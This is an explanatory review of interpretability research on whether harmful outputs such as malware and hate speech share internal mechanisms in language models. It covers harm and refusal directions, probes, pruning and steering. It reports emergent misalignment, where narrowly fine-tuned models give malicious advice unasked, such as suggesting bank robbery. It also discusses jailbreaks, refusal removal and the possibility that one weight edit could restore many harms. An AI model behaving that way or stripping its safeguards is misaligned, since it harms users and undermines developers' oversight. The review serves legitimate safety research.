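# Do different kinds of harmful output share one internal substrate in language models?

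## What it would mean for harmful outputs to share one substrate

Companies that build large language models try to keep them from producing harmful text, which researchers sort into categories such as malware, hate speech, privacy violation and physical harm. These categories require very different knowledge, since writing a computer virus takes programming skill that insulting an ethnic group does not. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks like these, have nonetheless begun to ask whether harmful outputs depend on the same internal parts of a model or whether each category has its own.

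Two findings give reason to take the question seriously. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on incorrect health advice, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to health. Another copy, trained on incorrect car maintenance advice, answered a request for quick ways to make money with a list that started with robbing a bank. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) identified a tiny set of parameters that a model relies on to write malware. When they set those parameters to zero, the model also became much worse at producing hate speech.

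The subject matter doesn't explain this, since wrong advice about cars contains no information about bank robbery. The most obvious thing the harmful categories share is that people object to them, and even that connects them only loosely. The 11 categories used in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) include political campaigning and tailored financial advice alongside child abuse and malware. A model could have learned separate machinery for each category, or it could have learned something more general, such as which requests an assistant declines or how a malicious character talks, and linked the particular harms to that. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), from the group that first reported the spread from narrow training to broad misbehaviour, offers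 the hypothesis that the same internal features drive many harmful behaviours. It also calls the cause an open question, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark paper from November, still describes it as contested.

### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers it learns in training, and they stay fixed when someone uses the model. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model used in many of these experiments, has about eight billion of them. Activations are the numbers the model computes while it processes a particular text, so they change with every prompt. A researcher can intervene on either. Setting a weight to zero changes the model itself, whereas a change to the activations lasts only as long as the researcher keeps making it.

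Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a list of numbers, several thousand long in a model of this size, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer holds an attention module, which carries information from one token's position to another's, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both add to the list and neither replaces it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this step as a sum, which in words (and without a rescaling called layer normalisation) comes to:

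> state after the layer = state before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Every layer repeats this process, so the state at any depth is the token's starting numbers plus everything the components so far have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. It works as a shared channel because a component can use what another component added twenty layers earlier.

The activations at one position form a vector, a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and some properties of a text appear to correspond to directions in that space. If harmful prompts are, on average, further along a certain direction than harmless ones, that direction carries information about harm. A researcher can then shift the activations along it to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

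"The same parts" can mean the same weights or the same directions. Two kinds of harmful output can share one without the other, because different weights may write to one direction, and a single block of weights may write to different directions depending on the input.

Sharing is also trivial in one sense, because every prompt runs through every layer of a standard transformer, so malware, hate speech and a soup recipe all use the whole network. The narrower claim worth testing is that some parts of the network matter a great deal for several categories of harm and very little for harmless work. Even those parts would not be a complete mechanism, since writing malware also takes grammar and programming. Orgad and colleagues present the weights they identify as necessary but not sufficient for harmful answers, because a model that keeps only those weights collapses.

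### From pretraining to refusal

A model acquires its knowledge and its safeguards at different times. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole training sequence for an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token across as many as 5.9 trillion tokens of web text, academic papers and other sources. Two shorter stages follow, one on 100 billion tokens rich in code, mathematics and general knowledge, the other on long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text but has had little training in acting as an assistant.

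Post-training supplies that. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimisation, it gets pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other, and shifts towards the better one. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and each answer's score determines whether similar answers become more or less likely. Post-training takes much less time than training the base model, about nine days compared with about 47 for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.

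Alignment training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to behave as its developer intends, including refusing harmful requests. Fine-tuning is a broader term for any further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it.

Refusal seems to come mostly from the late stages of training. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) examined checkpoints saved during Olmo 3's training and found that the model's representation of moral content had settled by the end of pretraining, whereas the direction that governs refusal had only a weak precursor in the base model. A developer can also leave refusal out. Wang and colleagues worked with a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to answer every query after filtering refusals out of its post-training data.

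Alignment training, then, can teach a model to refuse while leaving much of its harmful knowledge in place. A jailbreak is any technique that gets a safety-trained model to answer what it would normally refuse, by acting on either the prompt or the model itself. Jailbreaks matter as a test condition for whether harmful outputs share internal parts, because a model that cannot write malware looks the same from the outside as one that merely declines to, until the refusal is removed.

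### Four jobs that go by the name of harmfulness

Park and colleagues build their experiments on matched prompts. In one pair, the first prompt asks how to use a stolen ID to claim someone else's tax refund, and the second asks how to file correctly for one's own. This pair helps distinguish several things that researchers all call harmfulness.

*Recognising harm* means that the model's activations differ between the two prompts in a way that tracks the harm, whatever the model then writes. *Refusing* is declining the request about the stolen ID. *Producing a harmful answer*, or harmful compliance, is writing usable instructions for the fraud. *Misbehaving unasked* is recommending cheating in reply to the innocent prompt, where the user wants to file an honest return. Researchers call this last behaviour emergent misalignment when it appears across unrelated topics after fine-tuning on one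 narrow kind of bad answer.

The evidence suggests that detecting harm, refusing, complying with harmful requests and doing harm unasked are at least partly separate in language models. *HARC* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B the direction for harmfulness diverges from the direction for refusal, most of all in the late layers, and that the same structure appears in five model families. A model could therefore represent a prompt as harmful without refusing it. Doing harm unasked also seems to involve more than a loss of refusal. Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on insecure code mostly still refuse openly harmful requests, even though they misbehave elsewhere. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests do comply, but they show no comparable misbehaviour on innocent questions.

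This four-way division could be finer. Orgad and colleagues, for example, split recognition into detecting that a request is harmful and explaining why it is. But four categories are enough to clear up much of the confusion. Papers on a "harmfulness direction" are usually about recognition and papers on "harmful weights" are usually about production, so two such papers can reach opposite conclusions about whether a substrate is shared and both be right.

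### Two questions

Picture a grid with a row for each harm category and a column for each job. One question runs down a column: within a single job, do malware, hate speech and the rest use the same parts? The other runs along a row: do recognising, refusing, producing and misbehaving unasked use the same parts as each other? (The grid is untidy in its last column. Nobody has requested harm there, so the rows are the subjects of the narrow training, such as medicine, finance or code.)

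Whether different categories of harmful output share a mechanism is a separate question from whether production and recognition share one. A model might use one set of weights to produce every category of harmful answer and an entirely different set to recognise them. Conversely, it might have one self-contained unit that handles recognition, refusal and production for malware, and another that does the same for hate speech. Either model could be called unified or fragmented, depending on whether the comparison is between categories or between production and recognition.

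In practice, evidence about one of these questions can be mistaken for evidence about another. Suppose one refusal mechanism handles every category, and a researcher makes a change that happens to activate it. Harmful answers will then become less common in all categories at once, which will look like evidence that the categories share the parts that produce harmful answers, even if those parts are separate. This could have affected the malware result, because Orgad and colleagues found that their altered models refused more often than before, including on some harmless requests. They therefore also measured harmful answers with refusal disabled.

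### Three answers

To either question there are, roughly, three possible answers. It is easiest to state them for categories within one job.

| Answer | What happens to hate speech if a researcher disables the parts found with malware |
|---|---|
| One common mechanism | It falls about as far as malware does |
| A common core with category-specific additions | It falls, but some of it survives |
| Separate mechanisms | It stays where it was |

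These answers differ mainly in degree, and the middle one covers a wide range, since the shared core could account for nearly everything or for rather little. Park and colleagues give the clearest version of the middle answer. They took the direction that marks harm in each category, subtracted the part it shared with a general harm direction, and tested the remainder. For hate speech and adult content, the remainder was still enough to make models judge harmless instructions harmful. For several other categories, it carried little information beyond the topic.

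The answer can depend on where a researcher measures the model's activations. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) measured how they changed when a single harm-related word was added to a prompt. Near the point where the model's answer begins, 21 of 24 such words shifted the activations in almost the same direction, with cosines of 0.82 to 0.96 to the shared direction (a cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means unrelated directions). At the position of the word itself, 70 to 88 per cent of the change was specific to that word, so a researcher who measured only there would have reported separate substrates.

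Evidence for separate mechanisms needs similar care. *HarmThoughts* (2026) reports that categories of harmful behaviour in the written reasoning of four models lie along distinct directions in activation space. Those categories describe how a model is being harmful rather than the topic of the harm. Also, directions that a classifier can tell apart may still have a large component in common.

The strictest answer, one common mechanism, is also the hardest to establish. Barez and colleagues warn that finding a direction that steers refusal does not show that the model represents refusal only in that form, because undiscovered structures may also contribute. Similarly, an intervention that works in every category of harmful output shows that the categories have something in common, but not how much else each of them uses.

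If harmful outputs share a common core, one edit could weaken many categories of harm at once, including some that nobody had listed, and one probe (a small classifier that detects a property from a model's activations) might detect them all. But someone with the weights who wanted the harmful behaviour back might also be able to restore every category with a single change. If the mechanisms are separate, developers have to find and guard against each category individually, and any category they overlook will remain unchanged.

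## How researchers measure whether two behaviours share parts

Researchers have four main ways to test whether two behaviours share parts. They can compare the directions that mark each behaviour in activation space, or count the weights or features that are identified for both. They can also disable the parts found with one behaviour and measure the other, or check whether each behaviour persists when the other's parts are disabled. These measures can give different answers for the same model, partly because each can fail in a different way.

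### Directions and the angle between them

Most comparisons of directions begin with a subtraction. A researcher runs harmful and harmless prompts through the model, records the activations at one layer and one token position, and averages each group. The difference in means is then:

> harm direction = mean harmful activation − mean harmless activation

Park and colleagues do this subtraction at every layer, at the last token of the user's instruction, with 100 pairs of prompts for each category. The subtraction cancels what the two groups have in common, such as the chat format, and leaves their differences, which may include more than harm. For example, if the harmful prompts happen to be longer, the direction will also encode length.

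An average can also hide variation between prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) checks for this by measuring how closely each difference lines up with the mean.

The usual way to compare two directions is cosine similarity:

> cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top line is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom line divides out their lengths, so the result depends only on the angle between them. It is 0 when the vectors are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

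Cosine similarity describes one layer at a time and doesn't measure what the model does with the information afterwards. Park and colleagues subtracted general harm from each category's direction and added the remainder to the activations of harmless prompts at a single layer. The remainder was at right angles to general harm at that layer by construction, but in later layers the activations usually moved towards general harm, and by more than they did with random right-angled directions. So a cosine of 0 doesn't prove that two behaviours are independent, nor does a high cosine prove dependence, since a model can represent something that it never uses.

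### How a shared baseline inflates similarity

Suppose that malware and hate speech share nothing inside a model. The mean malware activation M and the mean hate speech activation S are at right angles, the mean harmless activation H is at right angles to both, and all three have length 1. A researcher who uses the same harmless prompts for both categories gets the directions M − H and S − H. Their dot product is:

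> (M − H) · (S − H) = M·S − M·H − H·S + H·H = 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1

Each direction has length √2, so the cosine is 1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5. All of that similarity comes from H, which the researcher subtracted from both. The problem gets worse if the harmless prompts lie far from the harmful ones for an irrelevant reason, such as coming from a different dataset. With H five times as long, the cosine rises to 25/26, or about 0.96.

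Researchers can address this problem by giving each category its own harmless prompts, as Park and colleagues do with their matched pairs. If all the harmful and harmless means are at right angles to one another, every term in the dot product is zero, and so is the cosine. In practice, the harmless prompts for different categories will still have something in common, so matching reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. But when the pairs are closely matched, most of the difference between the harmful and harmless prompts should be the harm itself, which is what the researcher wants to measure.

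Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, found a version of this problem in three real models. They built one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and one for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces, using the same neutral instruction as the baseline for both. The component that differed between the two vectors made up only 5 to 8 per cent of their squared length, which for vectors of equal length means a cosine of about 0.84 to 0.9. Most of the rest amounted to a general request to apply an ethical framework. Adding either vector to the activations moved the answers' Kantian and utilitarian scores in the same direction, whereas naming a framework in the prompt raised one score and lowered the other.

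The two vectors did share a component, but it wasn't what either vector's name suggested. A comparison with random vectors would have missed this, because random vectors contain no such request. Xu and Sun found it by using each framework's vector as the control for the other. For a malware direction, the equivalent control would be a hate speech direction built in the same way.

### Effective rank

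With dozens of categories, a researcher can summarise all the directions at once. Singular value decomposition takes a matrix of the directions and breaks it into components at right angles to each other, each with a singular value σ that gives its size. The effective rank is the smallest number of components K that reaches a chosen share of the variance, here 95 per cent:

> (σ₁² + … + σ_K²) / (σ₁² + … + σ_n²) ≥ 0.95

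An effective rank of 1 means that nearly all the directions lie along a single line.

This measure has the same baseline problem. If 55 unrelated categories are measured against one harmless mean, and every pair has a cosine of 0.5 as in the example above, the first component carries 51 per cent of the variance, when it should carry less than 2 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent would still take 50 components, so a baseline of that size couldn't produce an effective rank of 1, although one five times as long could. The choice of baseline therefore matters for work such as *Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025), which trained 55 probes against one common set of ten harmless prompts.

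### Overlap between sets of parts

For weights, neurons or attention heads, researchers usually compare sets. They score every part for its importance to each behaviour, keep the top scorers, and divide the number of parts in both sets by the number in at least one:

> IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Intersection over union (IoU), which some papers call the Jaccard index, ranges from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. It can also compare more than two sets, as Li, Su and colleagues (2026) do with safety regions in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*. Each added set can only lower the IoU or leave it unchanged.

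Intersection over union (IoU) depends on the relative sizes of the two sets being compared. Orgad and colleagues found two sets of weights in Llama-3.1-8B whose removal reduced refusal in similar ways, and they report a near-zero overlap of 0.02 per cent. But one set was about 2,600 times as large as the other, so their IoU couldn't exceed 0.04 per cent even if the larger set contained all of the smaller one. If the reported figure is an IoU, about half of the smaller set lies inside the larger one.

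The scoring method also affects the measured overlap, sometimes more than the choice of behaviours does. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for the attention heads and MLP blocks behind six tasks, such as addition and science questions. The sets that two scoring methods found for the same task had an average IoU of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for the sets that one of those methods found for two different tasks. When they looked for single neurons instead of whole heads and blocks, the overlap between almost all pairs of tasks fell to near zero. IoUs from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the papers used the same scoring method, cutoff and unit.

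### What counts as a high number

If two sets each contain a random 1 per cent of the weights, then on average 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of all weights fall in both sets and 0.0199 fall in at least one, so the expected IoU is about 0.005. For two random directions in d dimensions, the typical size of the cosine is 1/√d, which is about 0.016 in the 4,096-dimensional residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B.

An overlap of 0.2 is therefore low compared with the maximum of 1 but well above chance. For two sets of equal size, it means that a third of each set is also in the other, when chance would give 1 per cent. A cosine of 0.2 is also well below 1, but it is nearly 13 times the value typical of chance. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) counts a cosine as above the baseline if it exceeds 2/√d, which is 0.031 here.

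Orgad and colleagues identified separate sets of weights for writing harmful answers, refusing, detecting harm and explaining it. They describe the four sets as largely disjoint because no pair has an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.033. That is low compared with the IoU of 1 that identical sets would have, but it may be far above chance. If each set holds about 0.001 per cent of the weights, as their harmful-response sets do, chance would give an IoU of about 0.000005, and 0.033 would be more than 6,000 times that.

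However, two behaviours can easily overlap more than chance would predict, because some parts of a model matter for almost everything it does. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) reports that the circuit for every task included every MLP. A harmless task provides a stricter control. Orgad and colleagues compare the overlap between two harm categories with the overlap between a harm category and trivia questions, layer by layer.

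Even two estimates of the same direction can have a cosine well below 1, so a moderate cosine between different directions can indicate more similarity than it seems to. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) built directions for emotions in a speech model, using separate halves of a group of ten speakers. The anger direction from one half had a cosine of only 0.65 with the anger direction from the other half, and 0.60 with the surprise direction. The 0.60 was therefore close to the highest value the data allowed.

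### Transfer, and why it shows only necessity

An overlap is a count, and the parts in it may matter a great deal to both behaviours or hardly at all. A transfer test addresses this directly. The researcher finds parts with one category, disables them, and measures another category:

> transfer from malware to hate speech = (hate speech score before − score after) / score before

Orgad and colleagues score answers with StrongREJECT, which automatically rates from 0 to 1 how readily a model complies with a harmful request and how useful its answer is. If removing the malware weights lowered the hate speech score from 0.6 to 0.15, the transfer would be 75 per cent.

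Such a test needs several precautions. A request for malware that steals personal data is also a privacy violation, so weights found with it could transfer simply because the two categories overlap. Orgad and colleagues had a model label each prompt with every category it fitted, dropped the prompts that also belonged to the test category, and checked the rest by hand. They also tested ordinary abilities, because pruning could reduce harmful output by damaging the model's ability to write anything. As a control, they pruned random weights matched to the chosen ones in number, location and size, and harmfulness did not change.

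If the transfer is high and the controls hold, both categories require something that the researcher disabled. This shared part may not be the whole mechanism, or even most of it. Removing a car's battery, for example, disables both the starter motor and the headlights, although they are different devices.

A part is sufficient for a behaviour if it produces the behaviour by itself, and the weights that Orgad and colleagues found fail that test. Steering comes a little closer, because researchers add a direction and check whether the behaviour appears, but the rest of the model still contributes.

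Low transfer is ambiguous too. The two behaviours may rely on different parts, or a backup may have taken over when the researcher removed a part that both normally use.

Even a part that both behaviours need may do different work for each. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) points out that an attention head can respond to different facts in different tasks, and can affect later components differently. A part may also do the same general work for every task. Li and Subramani found that disabling another task's heads and blocks reduced a model's accuracy almost as much as disabling the task's own, with an average gap of 0.7 percentage points for one scoring method. Measuring only overlap and transfer would therefore make addition and science questions seem to share a mechanism.

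Swapping parts between models is a more direct test of what a shared part does. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of a small model on harmful advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. Three attention heads ranked among the top five of 368 in all three copies, whereas three random sets of five would have about 0.001 heads in common on average. They then replaced the outputs of those heads in one copy with the outputs of the same heads in another. On average, the replacements reproduced 59 to 119 per cent of the original heads' effect on how strongly the model favoured misaligned answers. At least by this measure, the heads seem to have similar effects in all three copies.

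### Double dissociation

Double dissociation tests whether two behaviours are independent, whereas transfer tests check for dependence. It requires showing that removing the parts for behaviour A leaves behaviour B intact, and that removing the parts for B leaves A intact. Either result alone is weak evidence. For example, if pruning some weights stops a model from writing malware but not from recognising a request for it, the two abilities may be separate, or recognition may be easier and survive more damage. If pruning other weights stops recognition but not writing, a difference in difficulty can't explain both results.

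The method comes from the study of brain injuries. Orgad and colleagues apply it to two abilities, writing harmful answers and refusing, and report that each ability remained after they removed the weights for the other.

Two behaviours can show a clean double dissociation and still share parts that neither intervention touched. This is likely in Orgad and colleagues' procedure, because they exclude weights that matter for ordinary tasks before they prune. Any weights that writing and refusing both share with ordinary tasks therefore stay in place.

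### Reading overlap and transfer together

Overlap can be high when transfer is low, and vice versa, so it helps to measure both. In this table, "high" means well above chance and above a harmless control.

| | High transfer | Low transfer |
|---|---|---|
| **High overlap** | Both behaviours probably need a common part | The common parts do different work, matter little, or have backups |
| **Low overlap** | A few common parts matter a great deal, or one behaviour's parts feed into the other's | The mechanisms are probably separate, at this level of detail |

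Low overlap with high transfer is the easiest combination to misread, because a small IoU looks like evidence of separate mechanisms. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) warns against that inference, since a few shared connections may carry much of the information for both tasks. Orgad and colleagues found small overlaps between the weight sets for their four abilities, yet pruning the weights for one ability sometimes impaired another. They suggest that a weight can matter to an ability without ranking high enough to be included in its set.

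## Recognising harm: one general direction and what each category adds

Recognition is the easiest of the four jobs to study because the model only has to read a prompt. The researcher's choice of harmless requests for comparison strongly affects whether malware, hate speech and other harmful categories appear to share a harm direction.

### Fifty-five probes and almost one direction

The strongest claim for a single direction comes from Shah and colleagues. They worked with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and CatQA, a set of harmful questions in 11 categories of five subcategories each, such as racial hate, employment scams and tax planning. For each of the 55 subcategories they trained a linear probe at every layer:

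> probability of harm = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the output of the layer's attention module at one token, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training makes w point from the harmless examples towards the harmful ones, so w is used as that subcategory's direction. Each probe used ten harmful prompts from its own subcategory, and all 55 shared the same ten harmless prompts from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions.

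The probes averaged 0.90 accuracy on held-out data of the same kind. In every layer except the second-to-last, one dimension accounted for at least 95 per cent of the variance in the 55 directions, so the directions for weapons, tax planning and racial hate lay along nearly the same line.

Other results from Shah and colleagues make it doubtful that this line is the model's whole representation of harm. If it were, a new probe should do no better than chance once the line is removed. But when they removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a second set of probes, the new probes still averaged 0.87. The second set of directions was also close to a single line, with one component accounting for at least 84 per cent of the variance in every layer. So at least two directions separate harmful prompts from the harmless ones almost equally well.

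The probes also did badly on new data. Shah and colleagues combined all 55 into one detector, which flagged a prompt if any probe did, and tested it on 100 harmful prompts from another benchmark and 100 mathematics word problems. Accuracy averaged about 0.65, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and was 0.60 for probes trained on the residual stream. In the early and late layers, the detector mostly failed by missing harmful prompts, although combining 55 probes in this way should produce too many false alarms.

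Finally, they removed all 55 directions from the activations while the model answered 100 harmful requests. The share of safe responses went from 89 to 91 per cent, a difference of two prompts, when it should have fallen if the model relied on those directions to recognise harm. This is only weak evidence against reliance, because they removed the directions at just five of the model's 32 layers, and the other layers could have kept adding the same information to the residual stream. Steering along the main direction had a much larger effect, and at the best setting every response was safe. So the direction can influence Llama's responses, whether or not Llama depends on it.

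### What the probes have in common

The 55 probes detected nearly the same thing, but it may not have been harm, since their shared baseline could account for part of the similarity.

The words that score highest on the probes show signs of this. Shah and colleagues scored the words in 300 passages of ordinary and toxic text and listed the top ten for several probes. The lists for weapons (at layer 16) and data theft (at layer 19) shared nine words, including "Halifax", "Fairfield", "spokesman" and "the". The shared words look more like the vocabulary of news reports than the vocabulary of harm.

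They also sorted the 55 directions into clusters and compared the clusters with CatQA's 11 categories. The agreement averaged 0.0003, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. If the model had a distinct way of representing hate, the directions for racial hate and religious intolerance should have tended to land in the same cluster, but the clusters showed no such pattern. With only ten harmful prompts per probe, the differences between the directions may be mostly noise.

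A larger experiment suggests that such probes can rely largely on how people who compile harmful datasets phrase their questions. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to tell harmful datasets from harmless ones such as Alpaca. Accuracy was above 98 per cent on prompts from the same datasets, but one of the Llama-3.1-8B probes fell to 29 per cent on prompts from an unfamiliar harmful dataset. They then had a language model replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A Llama probe classified only about 21 per cent of these prompts as harmless. When they rephrased the same harmless content, the figure rose to 96 per cent. Shah and colleagues took all their harmful questions from one dataset, so any phrasing those questions share would show up in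 all 55 directions.

In *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, Maruyama and Pace (2026) extracted harm directions for seven categories at 39 points in the training of Olmo 3 7B, again using Alpaca for the harmless prompts. They scored each direction by AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. The scores were already very high near the start of training, when the network's weights were still close to random. The network couldn't yet represent a concept like fraud, so the scores must have come from surface features of the prompts.

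They also tested the directions on harmful prompts paired with the harmless rewrites that Wang, Wei and colleagues had made. On these pairs, the AUROC started near chance and tended to rise during training. So the model learns to represent harm, and a difference between harmful and harmless activations can capture it, but distinguishing it from phrasing requires a closely matched comparison.

### Subtracting general harm

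Park and colleagues provide that kind of comparison. They ran matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts through Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and kept only the pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one.

Every harmful prompt in their data is therefore also a refused prompt, so their results could confuse harmfulness with refusal. They guard against this by measuring at the last token of the user's instruction. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, had found that activations there group prompts by harmfulness rather than by whether the model refuses. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, largely confirmed this in 15 models.

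The general harm direction is the mean difference between harmful and harmless prompts, pooled about evenly over all 11 CatQA categories. The category residual is what remains of one category's direction after Park and colleagues subtract the part that lies along general harm:

> residual = v − (v · g) g

Here v is the category's harm direction and g is the general harm direction scaled to length 1. The dot product v · g measures how far v extends along g, and the subtraction removes that part of v, leaving the residual. The residual can be large even for a category close to general harm. If v and g have a cosine of 0.8, the residual is still 0.6 times as long as v.

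A researcher can average any set of category directions to get a general one, so its existence is not itself evidence that the categories share anything. Even if 11 category directions of equal length were all at right angles to one another, each would have a cosine of 0.30 with their average. Park and colleagues take the shared component as already established, citing Shah and colleagues, and study what it leaves out.

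They tested this with a method adapted from Zhao and colleagues. They gave the model a harmless request and asked whether it could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No", the correct answer. They then added a category residual to the activations at the request's tokens, in every layer, and counted how often the answer changed to "Certainly". This format separates judging whether a request is harmful from refusing it. When Zhao and colleagues steered along a refusal direction, the models generally still answered "No", whereas steering along a harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly".

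| Effect of the residual on judgments of harm | Categories |
|---|---|
| Largest in all three models | Hate, harassment and violence; adult content |
| Smaller | Child abuse; physical harm; illegal activity; privacy violation |
| Weak or absent | Malware; economic harm; fraud and deception; political campaigning; tailored financial advice |

In Qwen, the residual for hate raised the share of "Certainly" answers by 60.6 percentage points, compared with 5.1 points for the illegal activity residual.

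The three models rank the categories in nearly the same order. Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, was 0.97 between Gemma and Llama, 0.92 between Gemma and Qwen, and 0.89 between Llama and Qwen. A second set of 100 harmless requests gave similar results. Noise is unlikely to produce this much agreement, but the prompts could partly explain it, since pairs built on the same taxonomy would have the same quirks for all three models.

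The same residuals could also make the models refuse harmless requests, but here the rankings agreed less well (0.80, 0.75 and 0.59). In Qwen, for example, the hate residual changed many judgments but made the model refuse only 1.0 per cent of harmless requests, while the residual for illegal activity had a much weaker effect on judgments but made it refuse 7.1 per cent.

Malware is near the bottom of the table. Models may recognise malware as harmful almost entirely through the general direction, with the rest of its direction only marking the topic. The low ranking could also come from how the categories are pooled. Five of the 11 (illegal activity, malware, economic harm, fraud and privacy violation) are mostly about help with crime or deceit, whereas people object to hate speech and pornography because of what the text itself contains. An even average over the 11 will therefore lean towards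 crime, which would leave less for the crime categories to add. A taxonomy with six kinds of hate speech and one kind of crime might well reverse the order.

Park and colleagues gave every residual the same length before adding it, a quarter of the general harm direction's length in Gemma and Llama and 0.6 of it in Qwen. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding a fixed amount of each residual, not how much of the residual is present when the model processes a real hateful prompt.

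### From right angles to alignment

Each residual is at right angles to the general harm direction at the layer where Park and colleagues added it, but adding it usually moved the activations in later layers towards that direction. The shift grew as they added more of the residual, and it was usually largest when they added it in the middle or later layers.

A small example shows how this can happen. Let r be a residual and g the general harm direction, both of length 1 and at right angles. Suppose that the next layer contains a component that responds to r by writing 0.5g into the residual stream:

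> before the layer: r, with cosine 0 to g
>
> after the layer: r + 0.5g, with cosine 0.5 / √1.25 ≈ 0.45 to g

Later layers may likewise use a signal specific to hate speech as one input when they compute whether a request is harmful. Someone who measured only the earlier layer would find separate directions and might conclude that the model recognises hate speech separately, even though later layers combine both signals into one result.

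This also complicates Park and colleagues' first result. Adding the hate residual made models judge harmless requests harmful, from which Park and colleagues infer that the residual carries harmfulness beyond the general direction. But if later layers convert the residual into general harm, that general harm may have caused the judgment. Adding the residual while removing general harm from every later layer would test this.

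Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, found a similar structure with a different method. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse jailbreaks and decomposed the resulting change in its activations into components at right angles to one another. One dominant component predicted refusal. In an example prompt, a smaller component at layer 14 responded to words such as "imagine" and "fictional" and contributed negatively to the dominant component at layer 25, while others at layer 14 contributed positively. These components track how a request is framed, not its harm category, so they provide little evidence about malware and hate speech. But they are a second example of directions that are at right angles in one layer and influence each other by a later one.

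### Do harm directions carry over?

If categories of harm share a component, a direction found with some harmful prompts should also pick out others. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) supports this, reporting that a direction fitted to 100 examples per class separates harmful from harmless prompts in 12 models and on three benchmarks not used in the fitting. It also notes that such a direction is not a unique feature of the model, since it depends on how the researcher extracts the activations.

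A direction can remain useful after further training. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes trained on a base model remained about as accurate on its chat and reasoning successors, although the harm direction had turned by up to 35 degrees (a cosine of 0.82). Two directions can therefore differ noticeably and still identify harm about equally well. But the probes also flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

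Mishra and colleagues ran a harder test by rewording existing requests so that harmful ones looked innocent and innocent ones looked harmful. A detector built from the mean harmful and mean harmless activations had an AUROC of 0.65, even with 2,000 training examples per class. A simple classifier that weighs words and word pairs, trained on the same examples, reached 0.75. A linear probe reached 0.81, but a classifier that used a separate text-embedding model was close behind at 0.79. The probe had a clear lead only on harmful requests placed inside a persuasive argument, where it led in all 15 models. So the activations do contain information about harm that is hard to get from the wording alone, but a mean difference, which is how most directions in this literature are computed, may capture little of it.

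Few studies have directly tested transfer between categories of harm. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, built steering vectors from data on cybercrime, physical harm and toxicity and tested each on the other categories. Two simple methods showed little transfer, but they barely worked at all, so this result reveals little about whether the categories share a substrate. In a separate comparison, the usual mean-difference vector reduced the success rate of one jailbreak only from 41.1 to 40.7 per cent.

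The cosines that Maruyama and Pace measured are more informative. The directions for violence and non-violent crime lay close to the one for general harm, discrimination was further away, and hate speech and privacy violation were furthest. This order emerged within the first few thousand steps of pretraining and lasted to the end, although supervised fine-tuning moved hate speech and privacy somewhat closer. Maruyama and Pace used Alpaca for every category, which should have raised all the cosines, but the categories still did not merge. However, some of the separation existed before training, so part of it must come from the wording of the datasets. Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories than refusal directions do.

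Recognition best fits the middle of the three possible answers, a general component plus category-specific signals of very unequal strength. Hate speech stands out in both Park and colleagues' steering experiments and the Olmo cosines, which come from different models and datasets. The size of the general component is much less certain. The highest estimate, an effective rank of 1, comes from the study whose result a shared baseline could affect most, and the later layers may compute part of that component from the category signals.

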